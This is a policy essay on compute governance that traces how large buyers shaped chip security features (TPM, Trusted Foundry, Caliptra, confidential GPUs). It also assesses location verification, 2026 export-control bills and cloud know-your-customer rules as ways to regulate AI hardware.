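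Microsoft did more than the Pentagon to put TPMs in home computers. From July 2016 it required PC makers to include the newer TPM 2.0, switched on, in new models sold with Windows 10. In 2021 it made TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11, which excluded many older PCs. PC makers bought the chips, but Microsoft could set these requirements because most of them depended on Windows. The industry's own alliance and its business customers had already made the TPM standard in office computers, and Microsoft's requirements extended it to nearly everyone else.

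Use of the chip grew more slowly than its distribution. The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) still advised organisations to check that the TPM in each new computer was switched on. The NSA's *TPM Use Cases* (2024), published 17 years after the memo, lists identifying devices and checking their software among the benefits that the Pentagon expected from its purchases. It describes some uses as recommendations that might later become requirements. The purchasing rule put the hardware in place, but the Pentagon also needed software and staff to use it.

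### The Trusted Foundry

The Pentagon also wanted to know who made its chips. A factory can copy a secret design or add a hidden circuit to it, and by the early 2000s much of the world's advanced production had moved to Asia. In 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted suppliers. The following year the Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program, according to the Potomac Institute, and IBM became its main supplier under a ten-year contract. The Pentagon paid for secure handling of its designs and chips in an American factory, rather than for a new kind of circuit.

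The GAO later found that IBM was the only trusted supplier with leading-edge processes that met the Pentagon's needs. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had raised the lack of alternatives as an urgent issue, but the department did not act. At a 2015 U.S. House hearing, a member complained that the Pentagon took until 2009 to develop a strategy for secure chips, and only after Congress legislated.

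In October 2014 IBM announced that it would pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its chip factories, which were losing money. The Pentagon's contract was evidently worth too little to change IBM's decision. GlobalFoundries belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investment company. After a review of this foreign ownership, GlobalFoundries put the factories under a separate American subsidiary with its own security agreement, according to the Potomac Institute.

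Relying on a trusted supplier kept the Pentagon's chip supply secure but not at the leading edge. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reports that the government still relied on a single factory, which could make nothing finer than 32 nm. Apple had been selling phones with 16 nm processors since 2015. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, the trusted supplier, stopped developing the newest processes, so the Pentagon could no longer catch up through it.

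The Pentagon then looked for ways to use ordinary commercial factories safely. In 2017 it hoped to have access to several leading-edge factories by 2019. In 2022 the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* was still examining whether the department had prepared for the change. The new approach, "quantifiable assurance", relies on evidence about the chips instead of confidence in one factory.

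The older arrangement also continues. In 2023 GlobalFoundries won a ten-year Pentagon contract, the third in a row counting IBM's, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. The first award was $17.3 million and the spending ceiling is $3.1 billion, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Even if the Pentagon spends the full amount, it will pay an average of $310 million a year, about 4 percent of GlobalFoundries' 2023 revenue of $7.4 billion.

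The Pentagon paid commercial companies to try newer processes at an American factory. *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026) reports that Nvidia was among the companies that received money to run test chips on Intel's 18A process, and that Intel completed the programme in July 2026. The secrecy rules of the 1980s VHSIC programme had discouraged commercial chipmakers. RAMP-C instead tried to attract commercial customers to the Pentagon's supplier, because their orders could support a factory that military orders could not. However, running a test chip did not commit a company to large orders.

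### Caliptra

Cloud companies share some of the Pentagon's worries. They buy chips from many suppliers, and each chip starts by running firmware, low-level software that someone could tamper with before the chip arrives. A root of trust is the part of a chip that checks this software first, so every later check depends on it. Suppliers have usually designed their own roots of trust and kept the details secret, which makes it hard for a cloud company to apply one standard to all its machines.

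In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a root of trust whose complete design is public. They worked through the Open Compute Project, a group in which cloud companies and their suppliers share hardware designs. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* traces the project to separate requests from Google and Microsoft, which wanted different roots of trust in their suppliers' chips. AMD, which had received both requests, brought the two companies together on one design. SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to require Caliptra in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought for their data centres.

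The specification by the CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group for open chip designs, sets out how a chip starts and proves what it is running. In outline:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer writes a random secret into the chip's permanent fuses. It also certifies an identity key that the chip calculates from this secret.
2. At power-on, Caliptra runs code that nobody can change. It recalculates the identity key, and its hardware clears the unencrypted secret.
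3. Caliptra checks the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures on its firmware. If a signature is wrong, the firmware does not run.
4. Caliptra hashes the firmware and uses the result to calculate the next key. Altered firmware would produce a different key, so it could not pass for the original.
5. Each later program on the chip hashes the next one and stores the result in Caliptra before starting it.
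6. When another computer asks for proof, Caliptra signs the stored hashes. The other computer traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

Checking signatures can block unapproved firmware, while attestation only reports what ran and leaves the response to whoever requested the report. For example, an operator might refuse to send a customer's data to a chip that fails attestation. Neither protects against every attack. The specification doesn't cover attacks that involve opening the chip itself, and warns that someone who steals the secret during manufacture could impersonate the chip.

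Caliptra adds little to the cost of a large chip. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03 percent of the area of Nvidia's H100, and starts in less than 200 milliseconds. Getting competitors to agree is harder. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), major technical decisions need three-quarters of the votes on a committee of the four founders. Google and Microsoft therefore need at least one of the two chipmakers to vote with them, even though they are the customers.

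SemiAnalysis reported around late 2022 that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024. Caliptra's founders didn't finish version 1.0 until 2024, and Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that the first chips were then expected in 2026. The specification says Google and Microsoft have committed to using the design in their own cloud chips and AMD in its server chips, but these commitments don't show which products have reached customers.

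The public evidence of finished products is mostly about storage and specialised security chips:

| Company | Product | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleFlux | FC5116 storage controller | Announced in 2024, with production planned for 2025 |
| ScaleFlux | FC6116 storage controller | Samples to customers due in late 2026 |
| Axiado | Security chip for servers | Demonstrated with AMD server processors |
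| AMD | Venice server processor | New root of trust, but no mention of Caliptra |

None of the sources cited here confirms that a processor or AI accelerator with Caliptra was on sale in 2026. TechPowerUp carried the announcement of the first ScaleFlux controller, and StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026) carried that of the second. Axiado describes its own demonstration. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) lists protections, including encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, that could come from either Caliptra or AMD's own design. A Microsoft blog post, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), reports "broad adoption" but names no chip. In August 2026 the CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced talks on Caliptra by engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia, also without naming a chip.

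A new chip takes two to three years to develop and version 1.0 came out in 2024, so the delay is not in itself a sign of failure. Menting (2025) argues in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that cloud companies "dictate the direction" and that sellers of security designs will have to follow. The wide participation in Caliptra fits this argument, but the dates suggest that buyers have had less control over the schedule. Shortages could weaken buyers' position further. StorageReview reports that demand for AMD's best server processors exceeds supply, so a cloud company that rejected one over its root of trust might wait a long time for another.

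Microsoft moved faster with its own security chip. Cloud companies used to keep their most important encryption keys in central clusters of protected machines, which servers had to contact over the network. Microsoft designed a chip that holds the keys inside each server, and *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports that all new servers for its Azure cloud included the chip in 2025. Microsoft did not need competitors to agree on the design, but a chip beside a processor cannot replace a root of trust inside it.

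### Confidential computing on GPUs

Caliptra's founders wanted it partly for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. A cloud customer can encrypt data on a disk or a network, but the processor normally has to decrypt it, and someone who controls the server might then be able to read it. Confidential computing runs the customer's program in a sealed area of the machine that even the cloud company's software cannot enter. According to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, confidential computing requires each chip to prove it is trustworthy.

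AMD and Intel offered confidential computing on server processors first, but data lost this protection when a program sent it to an ordinary GPU. Nvidia added the feature to the H100, which it announced in 2022. The customer's protected program on the CPU requests an attestation from the GPU and checks it. The two chips then set up a shared key and encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU decrypts the data inside its own package and blocks the rest of the server from reading its memory. Encrypting the transfers takes time, so programs that move a lot of data between the chips slow down the most.

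By 2025 any Azure customer could rent H100s with this protection, according to Kelly. Microsoft was also offering a preview of a confidential version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Without such protection, customers might keep recordings of medical appointments or legal advice off the cloud.

It is less clear which customers asked for the GPU feature. Menting attributes growing demand for such protection to data-protection laws and to "sovereign" clouds, which promise governments and companies control over their data. Chipmakers have often charged extra for it, and Menting thinks cloud companies want to offer it more widely at lower cost. This general demand is weak evidence that buyers influenced Nvidia's design. An order or written specification from a cloud company before 2022 would be much stronger evidence. Still, customers who already paid for confidential CPUs had an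 obvious use for confidential GPUs.

### Protecting the buyer and restricting the buyer

Clipper, the TPM, Caliptra and confidential GPUs all use secret keys inside the hardware. They differ in who has control over the result:

| Feature | Who can unlock or approve | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Two federal agencies, acting together | Secrecy from the government |
| TPM | The owner of the computer | Very little |
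| Caliptra | The manufacturer and the owner, each with a veto | The freedom to run firmware that the manufacturer has not signed |
| Confidential GPU | The customer who rents it | The cloud company's ability to see its customers' work |

Clipper gave a phone's owner good protection against ordinary eavesdroppers, but the standard version of the phone did too, without giving the government a key. That key was useful only to someone other than the buyer. The TPM also had critics in the early 2000s, who feared that film and software companies would use it to control what people did with their own PCs. If Microsoft had used attestation mainly for that purpose, business customers might have been slower to accept the chip.

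Buyers will accept some restrictions that serve their own interests. Google and Microsoft agreed that they could not install Caliptra firmware without the manufacturer's signature, because the same rule stops attackers from doing so. A cloud company that buys confidential GPUs gives up the ability to see what its customers are doing, and can charge them for the added privacy. These examples are encouraging for anyone who wants buyers to accept limits, but confidential GPUs also make it harder for a cloud company to check whether a customer is breaking a rule.

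A cloud company uses attestation to check its own chips, but a regulator could ask for signed reports from the same hardware to check on the chips' owner. Some proposed mechanisms for enforcing AI rules would work this way. Caliptra could lower the cost of building them, since much of the circuitry would already be in the chip, but it would not give the owner a reason to send the reports.

Even when a security measure protects the buyer, one buyer's demand may not be enough to sustain it. The Pentagon wanted the Trusted Foundry for itself and was willing to pay for it, but too few other customers needed a secure factory for it to stay at the leading edge. The TPM spread because ordinary companies also worried about stolen laptops, and Caliptra has attracted chipmakers because more than one cloud company wants it.

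Customers with no better choice have bought chips whose restrictions did nothing for them. Chinese cloud companies bought Nvidia's cut-down H20 because US export rules kept them from buying the full H100. The US government relied on its own purchases to promote the Clipper chip and let phones with ordinary encryption stay on sale in the US, so American buyers had an alternative.

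## Can compute governance rely on a few large buyers?

Governments could rely on large chip buyers in two ways. They could count on buyers to demand governable chips, accelerators with features that help enforce or verify rules about their use. They could also use buyers as checkpoints, by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs, identify their customers and refuse service to those who break the rules. Either could happen without the other. A cloud company can check its customers' identities without replacing its chips, and a chipmaker can add a location check that no customer requested.

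Most of the history of chip buying, including Apollo's logic gates, the VHSIC programme, Clipper, the TPM and Caliptra, concerns customers who wanted features that chipmakers did not yet sell. Restrictions on chip sales and purchases are better evidence about checkpoints, where a government controls access to chips by regulating suppliers or buyers. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC's chips by regulating TSMC, and China kept foreign accelerators out of state-funded data centres by regulating the buyers. Both governments could act fast because neither rule required anyone to develop a new chip.

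### Why computing power suits regulation

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for compute governance. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. Training a leading model takes thousands of them in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, so large projects are detectable. Computing power is also excludable, because a seller can withhold chips from a particular user, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform. A few companies dominate chip design, EUV lithography and manufacturing.

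A government could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules. The paper's examples include an international registry of AI chips, limits on how many chips can be linked together, and training runs that start only if several parties approve. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, so some people at a major chip user were willing to discuss such controls. The authors disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable.

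Only one of the four properties concerns the number of companies in a market, and it refers to suppliers. If ten thousand companies bought accelerators, a government could still apply a rule at Nvidia or TSMC, and large data centres would still be easy to find. Having few buyers mainly reduces the work of oversight, because officials have fewer companies to inspect.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making cloud companies intermediaries between governments and AI developers. These companies would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some of their claims, and restrict service for those who break the rules. Airlines already play a similar role when they check passengers and refuse boarding on a government's behalf, as do banks when they guard against money laundering.

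Cloud companies could do much of this with information they already have. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40 percent busy. In 30 days they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. These chips would reach that threshold in about 290 days. The company can make this estimate from its bills and basic technical records, without seeing the customer's code.

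A cloud company cannot tell from those records what data a customer used or whether they ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. Using chip buyers as checkpoints would also need new technology for this, and cloud companies might have a commercial reason to ask for it.

### Location checks and other chip features

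Location verification is the chip feature closest to becoming a legal requirement. In the version that relies on "pings", a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the chip's distance d must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem nearer unless someone has copied its key.

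The method is meant to catch a simple kind of smuggling. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes smugglers who declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and then send the chips on to China. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it has a commercial interest in the remedy.

The chip industry has said different things in public and in private about how hard it would be to track chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster the company could do it. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia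 did not respond to a request for comment.

Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool was already in use on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small number compared with Nvidia's shipments to China alone in the first half of 2026, which were roughly seven times as large. This deployment also shows only that the tool works when customers cooperate, which smugglers will not do.

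The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature would give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the feature, replies that pings can protect privacy and would not enable government surveillance. The danger depends on what else the feature can do. A chip that officials could switch off remotely would be a much more valuable target than one that only answers pings, which reveal roughly where it is.

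Other hardware-enabled mechanisms need more research. A chip that reports what kind of program it is running, or that cannot join a large cluster without permission, has to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access and months to work on it. Caliptra's specification does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip. Sastry and colleagues note that companies and governments are piloting some governance ideas, while others still need fundamental research. Large buyers could make the most difference to these unfinished features, because nobody can buy them yet.

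### Bills and rules in December 2026

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a national-security group that endorses the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to China.

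By July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, expected the Senate's annual defence bill to include it along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over accelerator exports, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) attributes much of the later momentum to a spy scandal in November, which followed reports of a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain with Congress.

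Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defense bill, and that leaders expected to release the text within days. The bills were close to becoming law but were not yet law.

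The Chip Security Act may require less of chipmakers than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the House committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported accelerators. The department would choose the mechanism, and both pings and periodic visits by auditors would qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit.

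The same text limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, so it would give chipmakers a reason to adopt existing technology but not to invent new technology. The Senate version goes further, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would impose a location requirement after 180 days and require a study, due within a year of enactment, of tamper prevention and ways to verify what a chip is doing. Commerce could then require such features within two years of the study. If Congress passed that version in December 2026, those features might not become compulsory until late 2029.

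Rules for cloud companies are further along. Under the 2023 executive order, the government had begun to require them to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries (BIS, 2026).

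Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is a combined arithmetic score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, far fewer than the few thousand H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large order among several sites.

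In practice, this is a know-your-customer rule, because a cloud company must find out where each large user's ultimate parent company is based. Data centres that already served such companies had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm thinks some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements are open to challenge. Nvidia supports a law that would give the rule a firmer legal basis.

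| Measure | Who wants it | Who must act | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification or audits | Members of both parties, AI safety and security groups, GeoComply | Companies exporting accelerators | Due to join the defence bill |
| Tamper prevention and workload verification | Sponsors of the Senate bill | Chipmakers, if Commerce agrees after a study | Proposal |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia, under pressure from Congress | Smaller cloud companies outside the US | Company policy |
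| Licences for remote access by Chinese companies | Commerce, Treasury and the National Security Council | Exporters and data centres | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Members of Congress | Cloud companies with Chinese customers | Proposal |
| Rewards for reporting export violations | The Senate | Whistleblowers | Passed by the Senate in May, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026) |

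None of the supporters of location verification named here is a large chip buyer. Cloud companies have asked for protection against tampered firmware and stolen data, while Congress mostly wants to know whether China is using American chips. The owner of a data centre in Virginia already knows where its chips are, so a location check is of little use to it.

Foreign buyers might see more value in location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that Commerce could approve more exports if it could tell where the chips went. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned operations. A Malaysian cloud company might ask for chips with location verification if that made a licence easier to get. It would then have its own reason to demand governable chips, but only because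 a government had restricted exports.

### Five conditions in the earlier cases

Earlier buyers' success depended on more than the size of their orders. The table compares nine cases by the buyer's share of purchases, its own interest in the result, agreement among buyers, the supplier's other options, and who paid.

| Case | Share of purchases | Buyer's own interest | Unity | Supplier's alternatives | Who paid | Result |
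|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1962–65 | 72–100% | Strong | Agencies had similar needs | Almost none at first | Government, through high prices | Volume production |
| VHSIC, 1980–90 | About 10% or less | Strong, but weapons managers avoided the chips | Pentagon divided | Large civilian market | Pentagon | Chips somewhat sooner, and VHDL |
| EUV, 2012–19 | Three leading buyers | Strong | United | Older machines | ASML and buyers | Success, years late |
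| 450 mm wafers, 2008–16 | The same three | Strong only for the largest | Broke down | 300 mm machines | Mostly suppliers | Abandoned |
| Clipper, 1993 | Tiny share of all phones | Government's, not private users' | Government alone | Phones without the chip | Mostly US agencies | A few thousand units |
| TPM, from 2006 | Pentagon probably under 1% | Strong | Businesses agreed | Many other PC buyers | PC buyers | In nearly all PCs |
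| Trusted Foundry, from 2004 | Small | Strong | Government alone | Commercial orders | Pentagon | Secure but outdated factory |
| Caliptra, from 2022 | Two leading cloud companies | Strong | United, with two chipmakers | Many buyers in a shortage | Members shared the work | Finished design, few confirmed products |
| HBM4, 2024–26 | Nearly a fifth of SK hynix's revenue | Strong | Others also wanted speed | Other AI customers | Nvidia, through orders | Sooner and faster |

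A buyer's share of purchases is by itself a poor predictor of whether it gets what it wants. The Pentagon bought very few of the world's PCs but got the TPM because businesses wanted it too, while three of the largest equipment buyers failed to get 450 mm machines. Benefit to the buyer is a more consistent requirement, since every successful feature helped the people who bought it. But it was not enough, because the Trusted Foundry also helped its buyers and still fell behind.

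Nine cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions affect one another. For example, a large buyer leaves the supplier with fewer alternatives, and buyers with the same interests find it easier to agree. The cases do suggest that a feature that benefits its buyer only slightly needs something else to compensate, such as a law, a subsidy or the lack of any other chip to buy.

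Today's buyers meet different conditions when the feature in question is one that helps a regulator:

| Condition | Hyperscalers | AI developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases | More than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales | Large, but mostly through cloud companies | Probably small directly, larger where the state funds data centres |
| Own interest | Strong for security, weak for reports to a regulator | Weak, unless rivals face the same limits | Strong |
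| Unity | Agreed on Caliptra, but compete for chips | Direct rivals | Divided, especially the US and China |
| Supplier's alternatives | Many buyers waiting | Many buyers waiting | Many buyers waiting |
| Ability to pay | High | Depends on investors and future sales | High, if legislators approve |

Hyperscalers have the money and order volume to push chipmakers to add a feature, but little reason to do so when its main user is a regulator. Governments have a reason to push for such a feature but don't buy enough chips. The US government was in a similar position with the Clipper chip, but it can now regulate the sale of accelerators as well as buy them.

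The cost of the circuitry is unlikely to determine whether large buyers adopt these checks, since a design like Caliptra takes up very little of a large chip. A buyer would lose more if a faulty check stopped a cluster worth billions of dollars, or if a customer moved to a cloud company that doesn't report to anyone. A rule that covers every competitor would prevent much of that loss of customers, so an AI developer might support a requirement that it wouldn't adopt alone.

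### Objections to relying on buyers

A cloud company is well placed to check its customers' training runs, but not its own. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent from them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and found that many play several roles at once. Heim and colleagues want a company's internal use to be treated like any other customer's, so that it cannot avoid oversight by calling a training run its own.

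This closes the legal gap but leaves the company reporting on itself. Banks must report on their customers, but regulators also examine the banks. Officials would need similar outside evidence about the company, such as the chipmaker's delivery records, electricity use or signed reports from the chips. A cloud company's records on independent customers, however, could be useful straight away.

Companies can also change their voluntary commitments when competition changes. In February 2026, Anthropic, which has arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, The Next Web reported in November. Buyers could likewise drop a promise to buy only governable chips, especially during a shortage. Contracts would bind them for longer, and a security circuit stays in a chip after its owner changes policy, although the owner may stop sending reports.

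Governments have not been more consistent. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for accelerators. By May, the Trump administration had said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of it. A chipmaker that had spent two years developing a feature for that rule would have lost its reason to finish. Buyers with a lasting commercial interest in a feature may therefore support long research projects more reliably than an AI company's safety policy or a regulation that the next president can cancel.

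Antitrust law could make joint demands risky. If the largest cloud companies agreed to refuse any accelerator without a certain feature, they might exclude a smaller chipmaker that could not afford to add it. An open standard that any company can use, like Caliptra, is easier to defend than a private agreement to boycott, and a legal requirement would remove the need for an agreement. Heim and colleagues note that American and British authorities were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expect oversight duties to have a limited effect on competition, since the duties would apply only to companies able to host very large projects.

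More broadly, regulators could come to depend on the companies they oversee. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of compute governance and recommend exempting small-scale computing. This would spare smaller companies the cost of compliance, but it would leave the largest companies with more information about their customers and more say over who gets computing power.

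Large buyers are also becoming less dominant as Nvidia sells more to smaller cloud companies and other customers. A scheme confined to the five largest cloud companies would miss a growing part of the market, including the foreign clouds that worry Congress most. However, smaller companies depend more on Nvidia for scarce chips and sometimes for financing, so Nvidia can impose conditions on them, as it did with Fleet Intelligence. It did not announce the same requirement for hyperscalers.

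Even a determined buyer has to wait for research. A new chip takes two to three years, and millions of accelerators without the new feature will already be running when it arrives. Fast growth makes these older chips less of a problem by shrinking their share of all computing power. If the computing power sold each year doubles and every old chip stays in use, chips sold before the change would make up half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. An eighth could still be enough for many dangerous projects.

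Falling costs make that remainder more important, because any fixed threshold will miss more work over time. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that decline came entirely from using less computing power, work that takes 750 H100s today would take about 58 after one year and four or five after two. The number of chips needed actually falls more slowly, because part of the saving comes from cheaper hardware and lower prices. Epoch's estimate also covers running models, not training them.

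A regulator could lower the threshold, but this would bring in many more customers and weaken the case for dealing with only a few. It could instead keep the threshold and watch the most advanced models, which the best-funded companies will usually build first. Overseeing large buyers would give warning of new capabilities before they become cheap, but would not stop them from spreading. Sastry and colleagues similarly advise governments to periodically review which computing technologies they control, and warn that specialised models can be dangerous without much computing power.

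### Buyers and suppliers as points of control

Akimitsu's concentration index lets us compare buyers with upstream companies. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu also measured the use of leading AI models, which scored about 1,150.

| Point of control | Equivalent number of equal firms | What its companies can know | What they can do |
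|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 8.7 | How they trained their own models | Change or stop their own projects |
| Cloud services | 7.1 | Who is renting chips and how much they use | Refuse service within hours |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2.4 | How many stacks each chip designer buys | Limit future accelerators |
| Advanced packaging, mainly TSMC | 1.2 | Which designs it is making and for whom | Stop making a design |
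| EUV machines, ASML | 1 | Which factories have its machines | Limit future factories |

American antitrust standards treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, so neither the model market nor the cloud market qualifies. Cloud market shares are only a rough guide to who owns accelerators, but the cloud market's score is too far from ASML's 10,000 for that to matter. A government that only wants to deal with as few companies as possible should focus on upstream suppliers such as ASML.

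Companies in the most concentrated parts of the supply chain know the least about how chips are used. ASML can identify the factory that bought a machine, but not the AI developer that will rent an accelerator made with it several years later. Cutting off ASML's sales would leave existing accelerators running. TSMC knows its direct customers, but in 2024 it found that chips it had made for another company had ended up with Huawei. US rules now require foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gave foundries fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is not approved.

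Akimitsu points out that many upstream companies are abroad, beyond the reach of American antitrust law. The US government has controlled them through export rules and diplomacy, and the MATCH Act would put more pressure on allied governments. Cloud companies based in the United States are easier to regulate directly because a rule for them doesn't need the consent of the Netherlands or Taiwan. But if only the United States adopted such a rule, developers could move work to data centres in other countries.

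Nvidia has an unusual combination of advantages as a point of control. It is an American company that designs the circuits and firmware, can add an identity key to each chip, and updates its products' software after they are sold. A shortage weakens buyers' influence over chip design, and those who want an unusual feature may have to wait for it. But it also makes it easier for a supplier to add a feature that a regulator wants, because the supplier won't lose many orders even if customers dislike it.

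Nvidia, however, can add the feature only to its own chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium would need it too, and Google and Amazon are the main users of the chips they design. TSMC makes all three companies' chips, so a rule applied to TSMC could cover them all if officials specified exactly what a compliant design must contain. TSMC could check that the feature's circuit was present, but not whether anyone used it.

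Governments can compare these companies' records. If Nvidia had delivered 50,000 accelerators for a cloud company and that company's reports accounted for only 40,000, an inspector would know to look for the other 10,000. Location checks could help establish whether they were in storage, in an unreported data centre or in another country. Nvidia often sells to assemblers such as Foxconn, so the assemblers would have to record each chip's serial number and final owner.
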